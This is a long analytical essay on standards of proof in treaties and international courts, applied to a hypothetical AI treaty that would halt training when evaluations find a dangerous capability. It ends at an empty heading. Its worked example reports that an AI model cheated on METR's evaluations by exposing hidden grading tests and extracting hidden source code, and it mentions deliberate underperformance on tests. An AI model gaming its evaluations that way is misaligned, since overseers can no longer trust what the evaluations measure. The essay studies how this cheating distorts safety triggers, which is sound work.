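Each article of the 1999 International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism describes a situation in which a state must act, but the convention has no graded set of named standards of proof. Some of the descriptions assume that more has been established than others do. Article 9 requires an investigation when someone "alleged" to have financed terrorism may be in the country. Article 8 requires states to freeze or seize funds "used or allocated" for terrorism, as though the use were already known. Ukraine sued Russia under the convention in 2017, arguing that Russia had ignored fundraising for armed groups in eastern Ukraine.

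In *Ukraine v. Russian Federation* (2024), the International Court of Justice separated two questions. The first was how much evidence of terrorism financing Russia needed to have before a particular duty arose, which depends on the text of the article and the nature of the duty. The second was how convincing Ukraine's evidence had to be for the court to rule that Russia had broken that duty.

The convention gives no guidance on the Court's own standard of proof. Russia wanted "fully conclusive" proof, as in the genocide cases, and Ukraine wanted "sufficient" or "convincing" evidence. The judges held that the claims were serious but not as grave as genocide, so they required convincing evidence. They required the same for Ukraine's separate claims under the convention against racial discrimination, although Russia argued that a charge of a "systematic racial discrimination campaign" needed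 stronger proof. The judges never said how much certainty "convincing" evidence requires. Ukraine lost most of its claims under this standard, and proved a pattern of racial discrimination only in Ukrainian-language schooling.

How much evidence a state must have before it has to act varied from duty to duty.

| Duty | Evidence needed for the duty to arise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and detect funds (Article 8) | Less than for freezing | Ukraine pointed to no funds that Russia had failed to detect |
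| Freeze funds (Article 8) | Reasonable grounds to suspect that they are for financing terrorism | Not met |
| Investigate (Article 9) | A credible allegation with some substance | Met, and Russia broke the duty |
| Prosecute (Article 10) | At least reasonable grounds to suspect an offence | Not met |
| Assist another state's investigation (Article 12) | A request describing the terrorist acts and indicating that the funders knew of them | Not met |
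| Cooperate in prevention (Article 18) | No proven offence, but reasonable suspicion before restricting all funding to a group | Not met |

The freezing duty is the most instructive because the judges did not read the text literally. Russia argued that Article 8 applied only once somebody had established an offence, and the words "used or allocated" give that reading some support. The judges rejected it because freezing is preventive. But freezing also deprives people of their money, so the judges required reasonable grounds to suspect rather than a bare allegation. They found support in the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, and in Russia's own law, which allowed a freeze on "sufficient grounds to suspect".

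A court could read an AI treaty in the same way. The clause discussed earlier, under which training "shall halt when an AI system can" do the dangerous thing, seems to require proof that the system has the ability. But a judge could hold that the duty arises once a government has reasonable grounds to suspect the ability, since a halt is also preventive. Another judge might think a halt too costly to require on suspicion alone. Developers who want the treaty to leave out a standard of proof, hoping that courts will apply a demanding one, are therefore taking a risk.

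The same evidence can be enough to trigger one article of a treaty but not another. In August 2014 Ukraine sent Russia two diplomatic notes that named suspects, listed bank accounts and described what the money had bought. The notes were too vague about the alleged acts of terrorism, and about whether the funders knew of them, to require Russia to freeze funds, but they were detailed enough to require an investigation, which could uncover the missing facts. Russia replied in October that it needed "factual data" without explaining which, and almost a year after the first note it still seemed not to have identified several of the people named. The judges held that Russia had broken Article 9, which contains the duty to investigate.

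Under Article 9, a state must investigate information from any credible source, even if the details are incomplete, without first agreeing that the information is right. Roughly the same rule would suit warnings about an AI system from a whistleblower or a rival government. The Court excluded unsubstantiated allegations, which matters for AI because competitors could otherwise use complaints to take up the time of each other's engineers.

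Several judges disagreed about these thresholds. Tuzmukhamedov, the judge Russia had appointed for the case, considered the threshold for an investigation too low (*Separate opinion, partly concurring and partly dissenting of Judge ad hoc Tuzmukhamedov*, 2024). On legal assistance, the Court's president, Donoghue, objected that the majority had asked for too much (*Separate opinion of President Donoghue*). Article 12 obliges states to give each other "the greatest measure of assistance", and she wrote that the majority had added conditions "neither stated nor suggested" in the convention. A state asking for help with an investigation would now have to supply some of the evidence it hoped the investigation would produce.

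Donoghue's objection is a warning for drafting a duty to hand over a model for testing. If the clause does not specify how much suspicion triggers the duty, a court may require the evaluators to show evidence of a dangerous ability before they can run the tests that would reveal it. Stating that the duty applies without any prior evidence would prevent this.

### Provisional measures in trade law

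Trade law deals more openly with action on incomplete evidence. Under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, a government may provisionally restrict imports where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". It must base the restriction on the pertinent information it has, look for the missing evidence, and review the restriction within a reasonable time.

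The condition in Article 5.7 concerns the state of the science, not how likely the danger is, and trade judges have read it narrowly. In 2003 they ruled on Japan's restrictions on American apples, which Japan defended as protection against the plant disease fire blight. They held that evidence is insufficient only if it does not allow an adequate assessment of the risk. Researchers and growers had about two centuries of experience with fire blight, so Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, whatever doubts remained. An AI treaty that copied the wording could leave a similar gap. It would allow a provisional halt to a new system that nobody had studied, but might not allow one for a heavily tested system with contradictory results.

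The World Trade Organization's Safeguards Agreement lets governments shield an industry from a surge of imports. Article 6 sets a stricter test for acting before the investigation is finished. A government may do so only in critical circumstances where delay would cause damage that is difficult to repair, and only with "clear evidence" that the imports have caused or threaten to cause serious injury. The measure lasts at most 200 days and should be a higher tariff, which the government refunds if the full investigation does not confirm the injury or threat.

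This treaty requires "clear evidence" for an urgent measure, whereas in the Rohingya case the judges accepted less proof for their urgent order than for their final ruling. The negotiators probably chose the stricter standard because a government can easily invent an emergency to protect its own steelmakers, and requiring clear evidence makes that harder. Parties to an AI treaty may similarly worry that a rival that is behind in the race, and would gain from a halt, will invent an emergency.

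The time limit and the refund may be more useful to a drafter than the phrase. They reduce the harm of a mistaken measure, which makes it easier to accept a lower standard. A treaty could easily apply a 200-day limit to a halt. The refund would be harder to adapt, because a company cannot get back the months it lost to a competitor, although a treaty could compensate it for idle computers.

Both trade provisions also set out when a government may act, so a government that does nothing breaks neither. A capability trigger, by contrast, creates a duty to act. Trade judges mainly deal with governments that restrict too much, but a body overseeing an AI treaty would also have to deal with governments that find reasons not to halt.

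### From past conduct to a system's abilities

Most of these standards apply to something that has already happened. An athlete either took the drug or did not, so more evidence brings a panel closer to a fixed answer. But an AI system's abilities depend partly on what people do with it. Testers may later find a better prompt, or connect the system to new tools, and draw out an ability that earlier tests missed. An evaluator who is 90% sure that a system cannot do something may have good reason to be less sure a year later, even though the system is the same.

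Anti-doping practice is a better model than the Rome Statute for retesting AI systems that have been cleared. Article 20 of the Statute protects people from a second trial for the same crimes, which is fair to a defendant but would be reckless for a trained system. Anti-doping laboratories can store samples and analyse them again with newer methods for up to ten years, and the International Olympic Committee has taken medals from athletes whose samples from the 2008 and 2012 Games had passed the first time. A trigger clause could require developers to keep a copy of each cleared system so that evaluators can repeat the tests.

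The Rome Statute's main contribution is the use of a low standard of proof to obtain better evidence. In the invented trial from the earlier sections, 34% of novices completed the stand-in task, with a standard error of 10 points, about what 22 participants would give. That left a 66% chance that the system had crossed the 30% threshold. Suppose the treaty lets the Secretariat order a larger trial on reasonable grounds to believe that the system has crossed the threshold, but requires 75% certainty for a halt. The lower standard would achieve nothing without this power to order a second trial. A new trial with about 90 novices would cut the standard error to roughly 5 points. If 34% succeeded again, the chance based on the new trial alone would be about 79%, and the halt would begin. If only 27% succeeded, the chance would be just over a quarter, and training would continue.

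The highest standards of proof are less useful here, since a trigger finding punishes nobody. "Comfortable satisfaction" describes the state of mind of arbitrators who can consult decades of published awards. A biologist and a security engineer evaluating their first AI system would have nothing comparable to consult, and might be comfortable at very different levels of certainty. A drafter could leave out the phrase and keep the two limits, so that the Secretariat may never halt training on less than a balance of probabilities and may never insist on near-certainty.

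The duty to freeze funds is probably the nearest judicial precedent for a halt. A freeze concerns what may later be done with the money and burdens someone who may be innocent, and the judges weighed both facts before settling on reasonable grounds to suspect. But a freeze affects the funds under suspicion, while a halt would also stop companies whose own systems have given no cause for concern. The Court suggested that seizing funds might need a different threshold because it is more consequential than freezing them. By the same reasoning, reasonable grounds could be enough to suspend work on the tested system, and a general halt could require more.

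## Treaties that tell inspectors and councils what is enough to act

In Ukraine's case against Russia, judges decided years afterwards whether a government should have acted on the information it had. A decision to halt AI training would have to come while the training was still going on. A council of governments would probably make it, acting on a report from technical staff, as in nuclear and chemical arms control. Treaties in those fields rarely name a standard of proof, but they do set out what happens when the evidence is unclear, for example by making one side clear up the doubt or by fixing how many votes it takes to stop an inspection.

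### When inspectors cannot verify

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement, usually based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 19 of that model lets the IAEA's Board of Governors report a state to the UN Security Council and cut off the Agency's technical assistance if the Board finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion".

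The Board can act under paragraph 19 without finding that the state diverted anything, or even that it probably did. Suppose that a plant's records show 500 kilograms of uranium and inspectors can find only 460, with a margin of error of 5 kilograms. The missing uranium might have gone to a weapons programme, or a clerk might have entered a delivery twice. A Board that thought the clerk's mistake 70% likely could not find diversion on the balance of probabilities, but it could still act because the inspectors cannot say where the uranium is. The uncertainty therefore counts against the inspected state, which usually knows what happened and can remove the doubt by supplying records or opening a building.

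The paragraph gives the state some protection by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and to give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply any that is missing. The state can take most other disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding, so no tribunal can reopen it and no standard of review is needed. Paragraph 18 also lets the Board demand any action that is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while a dispute is pending.

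An AI treaty could not copy this rule word for word. Inspectors can weigh uranium, so a state with nothing to hide can usually satisfy them. Evaluators can rarely be as sure that an AI system lacks an ability. If a treaty required a halt whenever a secretariat was "not able to verify" that a system could not help a novice make a weapon, every large system would probably be halted permanently.

The rule would work better for things a cooperative developer can always provide. A clause could trigger a halt if the secretariat cannot complete its tests because the developer has withheld the full model or refused to let evaluators retrain it to remove its safeguards. A developer could then avoid this halt by cooperating, whatever the tests showed.

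### The Board's findings on Iran

The Board made a finding of this kind against North Korea in 1993, after the government refused inspectors access to two suspected waste sites, and reported the matter to the Security Council. It made another on 12 June 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites in Iran, and Iran had not credibly explained them. The Agency could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared uranium or kept outside its inspections.

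The resolution made three findings. One was a breach finding, that Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Another was that the Agency's Director General could not give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful, which raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material. This last finding describes what the inspectors know rather than what Iran did, so it is probably the closest existing precedent for a trigger finding. The motion passed with 19 votes for, three against and 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

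Iran replied that none of the Agency's reports had referred to non-compliance or diversion, Iran International reported. This objection does not affect the finding about verification, which needs no evidence of diversion. It is stronger against the finding of non-compliance, because under Article XII.C of the Agency's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance before the Board acts. But under the same article, the Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, and the Director General's report had described the undeclared sites in detail.

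None of the three findings had an automatic consequence. Under the Statute the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the article sets no deadline, and the Board put off deciding when to report and what to write. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States took part in the attacks, which lasted until 24 June (IAEA, 2025). In November the Board passed another resolution, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

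A year after the first resolution, the Board repeated its "not able to verify" finding by 21 votes to three, with 10 abstentions. The new resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), again put off the report to the Security Council. By then inspectors had gone nearly a year without checking Iran's declared stock of highly enriched uranium. Much of that uranium probably survived the bombing, according to Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026).

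Iran was refusing access, but the bombing had also made verification harder, and the United States, which backed the resolution, had taken part in the bombing. A rule that counts every failure to verify against the inspected state does so even when someone else partly caused the failure. Under an AI treaty, a rival could cause such a failure by hacking the computers evaluators were using for their tests. A drafter who borrows from paragraph 19 should therefore limit it to failures that the developer or its government could have prevented.

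### Snapback and the sincere belief of one government

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed it unanimously in Resolution 2231 (UN, 2015). Under paragraph 11, any state still in the deal could notify the Council of an issue that it "believes" to be significant non-performance, and nobody had to check whether the belief was right or reasonable.

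The same resolution set a higher standard for the Agency's Director General, who was to report a concern about Iran's commitments when he had "reasonable grounds to believe" that one existed, according to the UN's page on these reports. A government could start the return of sanctions on belief alone.

The Security Council normally needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member to impose sanctions, so Russia or China could have blocked them. Resolution 2231 instead required the Council to vote on continuing sanctions relief within thirty days of a notification. If that motion failed, the old sanctions came back. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to prevent their return, which is why lawyers and diplomats call the mechanism snapback.

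France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, used it on 28 August 2025. In their notification (E3, 2025), they said they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance "based on clear factual evidence", although the resolution required only the belief. In a separate statement, they pointed out that Iran had more than nine "significant quantities" of highly enriched uranium that the Agency could not account for. A significant quantity is the Agency's unit for roughly the amount of material that could be enough for one bomb.

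Russia and China proposed extending the arrangement for six months, to 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the relief. A week later, the Russian and Chinese proposal also received four votes. The sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, Greenwich time.

The objections had little to do with whether the three governments sincerely believed what they wrote. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France’s unlawful actions* (2025) denied that the letter was a valid notification. Russia and China argued that the three had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. Together with Iran, they called the process "null and void" and said that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October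 2025. In a later letter, the E3 (2025) rejected both claims and insisted that they had followed the resolution exactly.

The United States met a similar objection earlier, when it tried to use snapback in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018 but argued that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the Council took no action. Because snapback requires so little evidence, a state that wants to resist has to challenge the accuser's right to use it.

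Snapback restored the sanctions on schedule despite opposition from Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council. The IAEA Board's 2026 resolution treated Iran's older obligations under them as binding again. But Russia and China do not accept that the sanctions are in force, and sanctions are less effective when large economies ignore them. A halt that one major AI power refused to recognise would have a similar weakness, because that country's developers would keep training models while companies elsewhere had stopped.

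A trigger clause could use the reversed vote without letting belief alone start a halt. For example, a halt could start when a technical secretariat made its finding and continue unless the council voted within thirty days to end it. The evidence would then come from people who had tested the system, and a government that wanted training to resume would have to win a council vote.

### Voting rules in place of a standard

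Some treaties set a voting threshold instead of a standard of proof. Under Article IX of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request a challenge inspection on another party's territory. The request must include the information behind the concern. The inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members, a three-quarters majority, vote within twelve hours to stop it. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention.

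The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the opposite default. Under Article IV, its Executive Council would have 96 hours to consider a request for an on-site inspection, which would go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members voted in favour.

Neither rule has decided a real case, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. Votes in the IAEA Board can show how much the choice of rule matters, although they concerned findings, not inspections. In June 2025, 19 of 35 members supported the resolution on Iran, which was enough because the Board decides such matters by a majority of the votes cast. The test-ban treaty's threshold of 30 out of 51, or about 59%, would mean 21 votes in a body of 35. Under that rule, the 2025 resolution would have failed and the 2026 resolution, with exactly 21, would have passed. Under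 the chemical weapons rule, opponents would have needed 27 votes to stop either one, and they had three.

Most of the difference comes from states that would rather not take sides. In June 2025, eleven Board members abstained and two did not vote. The Board's rule ignored abstentions, but they would in effect have counted as votes against under the test-ban rule and as votes in favour under the chemical weapons rule. Governments with close ties to both sides often abstain, so whoever writes the voting rule for a trigger clause largely decides how their abstentions affect the result.

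The test-ban treaty also changes its default partway through an inspection. Within 25 days of starting work, the inspectors must send the council a progress report, and the inspection continues unless a majority of all members votes to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples would need a separate majority in favour. A halt could work the same way, with a demanding vote to start it and another to stop it early. Parties that worried more about a dangerous system than about an unnecessary halt could do the reverse.

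A vote count does not show how sure each government is. A test-ban inspection needs 30 votes, so 30 governments that are each 55% convinced can start one, but 29 that are each 95% convinced cannot. Some governments will vote with an ally without reading the evidence. This may be tolerable for an inspection, because it produces better evidence and does limited harm if it finds nothing. It is harder to accept for a halt to AI training, because a company that asked why it had to stop might be told only the result of the vote.

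Wan and colleagues give another reason to prefer inspections that go ahead by default. They conclude that matching verification to the level of risk depends most on how deeply inspectors can look and what triggers an inspection. The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, scored above their average for treaties on high-risk weapons because of its automatic triggers and its access. They also found that agreements among many states produce weaker verification than bilateral ones, even for equally dangerous weapons. An AI treaty with many members would start with that disadvantage, and a rule like the test-ban treaty's would add to it by requiring a coalition to approve each inspection.

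### An investigation team that chose its own standard

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. In June 2018 its members told its technical staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but did not say how sure the staff had to be. The staff set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which published its approach to certainty in June 2019, as it began work. In its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin, a nerve agent, twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

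The team used the usual definition of the phrase, what would convince a prudent person, and explained that most international fact-finding bodies apply this standard, including the UN's inquiries on Burundi and Syria. It also argued that the standard suits serious allegations that courts will investigate further, and compared it with the Rome Statute's test for an arrest warrant. The Convention also obliges the staff to tell the Executive Council about "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties" over compliance, so under a standard close to certainty the Council would not have received information it was entitled to have.

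The standard was low, but it did exclude some findings. The team reasoned that only the highest levels of the Syrian armed forces could have ordered such attacks, but the evidence was not good enough for it to name a specific chain of command. According to the UN, another OPCW mission examined two incidents in Kharbit Massasneh in 2017 and lacked reasonable grounds to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons there. The team applied the same standard to the armed group Islamic State and blamed it for a mustard gas attack (OPCW, 2024). That is some evidence against the charge that the team worked only against the Syrian government.

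On Ltamenah, the team went further than its standard of reasonable grounds required. It described its conclusions as the only ones it could reasonably have reached from the information as a whole, which resembles the International Court of Justice's test for genocidal intent. A secretariat that expects a hostile reception might likewise choose a low standard on paper but wait in practice for much stronger evidence. In an AI treaty, that delay could defeat the purpose of the low standard.

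The Russian Federation's *On the OPCW Investigations into Incidents* (2020) argued that the phrase "reasonable grounds to believe" showed that the investigators had been unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion. Most of the paper, though, objected to the evidence, on the grounds that the investigators had never visited the site, relied on anonymous witnesses, and received samples in another country months after the attacks from people whom Russia considered partisan.

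Some of these complaints would trouble a careful reader, particularly the delay between the attacks and the handover of the samples. But the investigators worked from a distance because Syria refused them access after its representative vowed not to cooperate, according to The Algemeiner's *US Accuses Russia of Helping Syria Cover Up Chemical Weapons Use*.

A stricter standard would probably not have satisfied either government. Russia's ambassador had called the team illegal before it reported anything, and TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* shows Russia still arguing that naming those responsible exceeds the Convention. An earlier joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Russia blocked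 the renewal of that body's mandate in 2017, after the body blamed Syria for another sarin attack. A drafter cannot expect the wording of a standard to persuade a state that denies the body's right to decide.

The team could not find Syria in breach of the Convention, because that decision belonged to the member governments. In July 2020 the Executive Council voted by 29 to three, with nine abstentions, to demand that Syria declare its remaining weapons within 90 days. Such a decision needs the votes of two thirds of all 41 members, or 28. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election and hold office in the organisation (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

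That vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, and DW notes that it needed two thirds. Only votes for and against counted. If abstentions had counted, the 87 votes in favor would have been 64% and the suspension would have failed. Syria called the decision illegitimate, according to Al Bawaba's *Why is Syria Condemning The OPCW?* (2021).

This sequence weakens one of the team's reasons for its standard. Reasonable grounds are enough for an arrest because a trial follows, at which judges demand much stronger proof. Here the governments imposed the penalty without a trial, by voting on a report the team had written to a standard meant for starting further proceedings. Little harm was likely, because suspending a state's vote is a mild penalty and Syria could have ended it by cooperating. If a secretariat's finding on reasonable grounds led directly to a long halt, the comparison with an arrest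 warrant would justify the halt only if a fuller review came soon afterwards.

After Bashar Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government gave the team full access for the first time. The team kept the same standard in OPCW (2026), which blamed Assad's forces for a chlorine attack in 2016. According to AP (2026), inspectors also found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, and the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026. The hidden weapons show that Syria's declaration was false, though they do not prove who bombed Ltamenah.

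### The rules compared

| Case | Words that permit action | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (paragraph 19) | The Agency is "not able to verify" | IAEA Board, by a majority of votes cast | The Board may act against the state | Findings on Iran in 2025 and 2026, with no report to the Security Council by June 2026 |
| Iran deal snapback | A participant "believes" there is significant non-performance | One participant, unless the Security Council votes to continue the relief | Sanctions return | Sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China reject them |
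| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | No standard, but the request must not be frivolous or abusive | The requesting state, unless three quarters of the Council object | Inspectors go | No state has ever requested one |
| Test-ban on-site inspection | No standard | 30 of 51 council members | Inspectors do not go | The treaty is not in force |
| Investigation and Identification Team | "Reasonable grounds to believe" | The team decides the facts, and member governments decide the consequences | The team makes no finding | Syria lost its vote in 2021 and regained it in 2026 |

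Where a rule in the table works against the suspected state, the immediate consequence is usually modest. A challenge inspection only sends people to look, and the IAEA Board may take its finding no further. Snapback is the exception, because a single government's belief could bring back heavy sanctions within a month. But it restored measures that the Security Council had already imposed on one country, Iran, which had accepted the mechanism when it agreed to the deal. None of these precedents allows a consequence as severe as a general halt on so little evidence, so governments would probably accept a similar rule for compulsory testing long before they accepted one for a halt.

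## Choosing the standard, with a worked example

A drafter can compare standards of proof by applying them all to the same evidence. Suppose a treaty halts training above 10²⁶ operations when the Secretariat finds that a system has a "50% time horizon" of more than 16 hours. This trigger is hypothetical, but evaluators use the measure and have published a result close to 16 hours.

### What a time horizon measures

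*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current method. METR runs a system six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes people. The system's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This 50% is an average, and success rates on individual tasks of that length vary widely. GPT-5, with a horizon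 of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

These tasks can measure time horizons up to about sixteen hours, and METR warns that any longer measurement is unreliable. METR (2026) reported in January that it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Negotiators could easily set a threshold near a test's limit, because they would want it above the scores of systems they already tolerate.

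### One result under every standard

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. Under METR's usual rules, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The Secretariat would have to estimate the probability that the true figure exceeds 16 hours.

One simple method is to treat 11.3 hours as the median and fit a bell curve, on a logarithmic scale, separately to each side of the interval. The upper end, 40 hours, is about 3.5 times the estimate. A 95% interval ends 1.96 standard deviations from the median, so one standard deviation on the upper side multiplies the estimate by about 1.9. The 16-hour line is 1.4 times the estimate, or 0.54 standard deviations above it, which leaves about 30% of the probability above 16 hours.

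The next table reverses the method to show how long a horizon the Secretariat would have to measure before it could order a halt, if its uncertainty were proportionally the same as Sol's. The certainties are the average answers of the American trial judges surveyed in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*. The judges were not asked about "fully conclusive" evidence, so the table uses their figure for reasonable doubt, following Milanovic's view that the two are the same in practice.

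| Standard | Certainty needed | Measured horizon that would start the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 42% | 14.1 hours |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | 50% | 16 hours |
| Balance of probabilities | 54% | 16.7 hours |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73% | 20.6 hours |
| Fully conclusive evidence, or beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 27.3 hours |

Sol's 11.3 hours is not enough for any of them. Some federal judges in McCauliff's survey put "reasonable cause to believe" as low as 30%, and Sol would narrowly miss even that threshold, because the unrounded chance is 29.5%.

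Another problem with the stricter standards is that they require a measured horizon of more than 20 hours, from a set of tasks that METR considers unreliable above 16 hours. The testers themselves would distrust any result that satisfied such a clause. A drafter who wants a strict standard therefore needs a lower threshold or longer tasks.

Poor measurement can also make a halt more likely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the wide interval to a test that the best systems have nearly exhausted. The same method gives Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of exceeding 16 hours. Its estimate is only slightly higher than Sol's, and its greater chance of exceeding 16 hours comes mostly from the longer upper end of its interval. If a treaty required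 only 35% certainty, Opus 4.6 would trigger a halt and Sol would not, largely because the evaluators knew less about Opus 4.6.

These percentages are rough. A 95% confidence interval means that if evaluators repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. It doesn't mean that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside a particular interval. Turning the interval into a probability requires an assumption about what was likely before the test, and the method here assumes that the Secretariat knew nothing else about the system. METR did know other things about Sol, and it does not regard its estimate as robust.

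### How the counting rule changes the answer

METR doubted the estimate mainly because Sol cheated. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, Sol's trial submissions contained code that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR's standard rule counts every such run as a failure, which gives the figure of 11.3 hours. If METR discards those runs, the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. If it counts them as successes, the estimate passes 270 hours, which is nearly seven working weeks according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

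| How the evaluators treat cheating | Estimated horizon | Chance that it exceeds 16 hours | Standards met |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | About 30% | None |
| Discard the run | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | About 96% | All |
| As success | Over 270 hours, with no interval given | Close to 100%, if taken at face value | All |

Moving from reasonable suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt raises the required certainty by 48 points but does not change the outcome in any row. Discarding the cheating runs instead of failing them raises the chance by 66 points and reverses the outcome under every standard. Negotiators could spend months choosing between "reasonable grounds" and "clear and convincing evidence" and still leave the decision to whoever scores the tests.

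Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether a system can do the work as instructed, but it probably underestimates a system that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. It also rewards a developer whose system cheats a lot, much as deliberate underperformance on tests would. Discarding the runs with cheating avoids guessing whether the system could have solved the task honestly, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success overstates how well a system can write software, but finding a hole in its own test shows a skill that matters for computer security.

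METR also considered evidence from outside its own tests. Other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond the best existing systems, and it concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Given this evidence, the 96% is probably too high, because it comes only from the runs that remained after METR removed those with cheating. A Secretariat could correct for this only if the treaty let it consider evidence beyond the tests in the annex.

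If the treaty left the counting rule open, the Secretariat might take a weighted average of the 30% and the 96%. The average would reach 50% when the 96%, which comes from discarding the runs, had a little under a third of the weight. An official could then decide whether an industry stops by raising that weight from a quarter to a third, without any change to the treaty or the test results.

### Human times and the choice of tasks

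The time people need for each task is also uncertain, because METR averages only the times of those who succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to Sol, its horizon under the usual cheating rule would be between 14.5 and 16.6 hours. The lower figure would meet reasonable suspicion, and the higher one would meet reasonable grounds and almost reach the balance of probabilities.

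The same reanalysis found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sol's chance of exceeding 16 hours would then be anywhere from about 3% to 88%. The post is one person's work and had no comments when it appeared, but its finding is plausible given how few of the long tasks METR has timed. The growth rate of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a trigger depends on their level.

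Different tasks can produce a very different horizon. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks internally. In October 2026 they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The 50% horizon on that work would therefore be around two hours, far from the treaty's threshold.

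*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and writer Ramez Naam, argues from such data that benchmarks badly mislead people about what AI can do. It cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam's own comparison uses a stricter test, 80% success, and finds that AI can manage real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Todd extrapolated his figure from another index and Naam adjusted OpenAI's data, so neither figure is a clean measurement. They also measure different things, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while office work is often ambiguous. If a treaty said only "time horizon", a government that wanted a halt could cite Todd and one that opposed it could cite Naam.

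The tests are also changing, and METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly where a computer can check the answer, but did worse where the work called for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

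A clause that named the June tasks would have been out of date within five months. One that named "METR's current tasks" would let a private organisation change the threshold by revising those tasks. The treaty could instead name a version of the tests in an annex and let the parties replace it by a vote, but only after the Secretariat has run the old and new versions on the same systems. The parties would then know which systems the change would put over the threshold.

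### Choosing a standard from the costs of error

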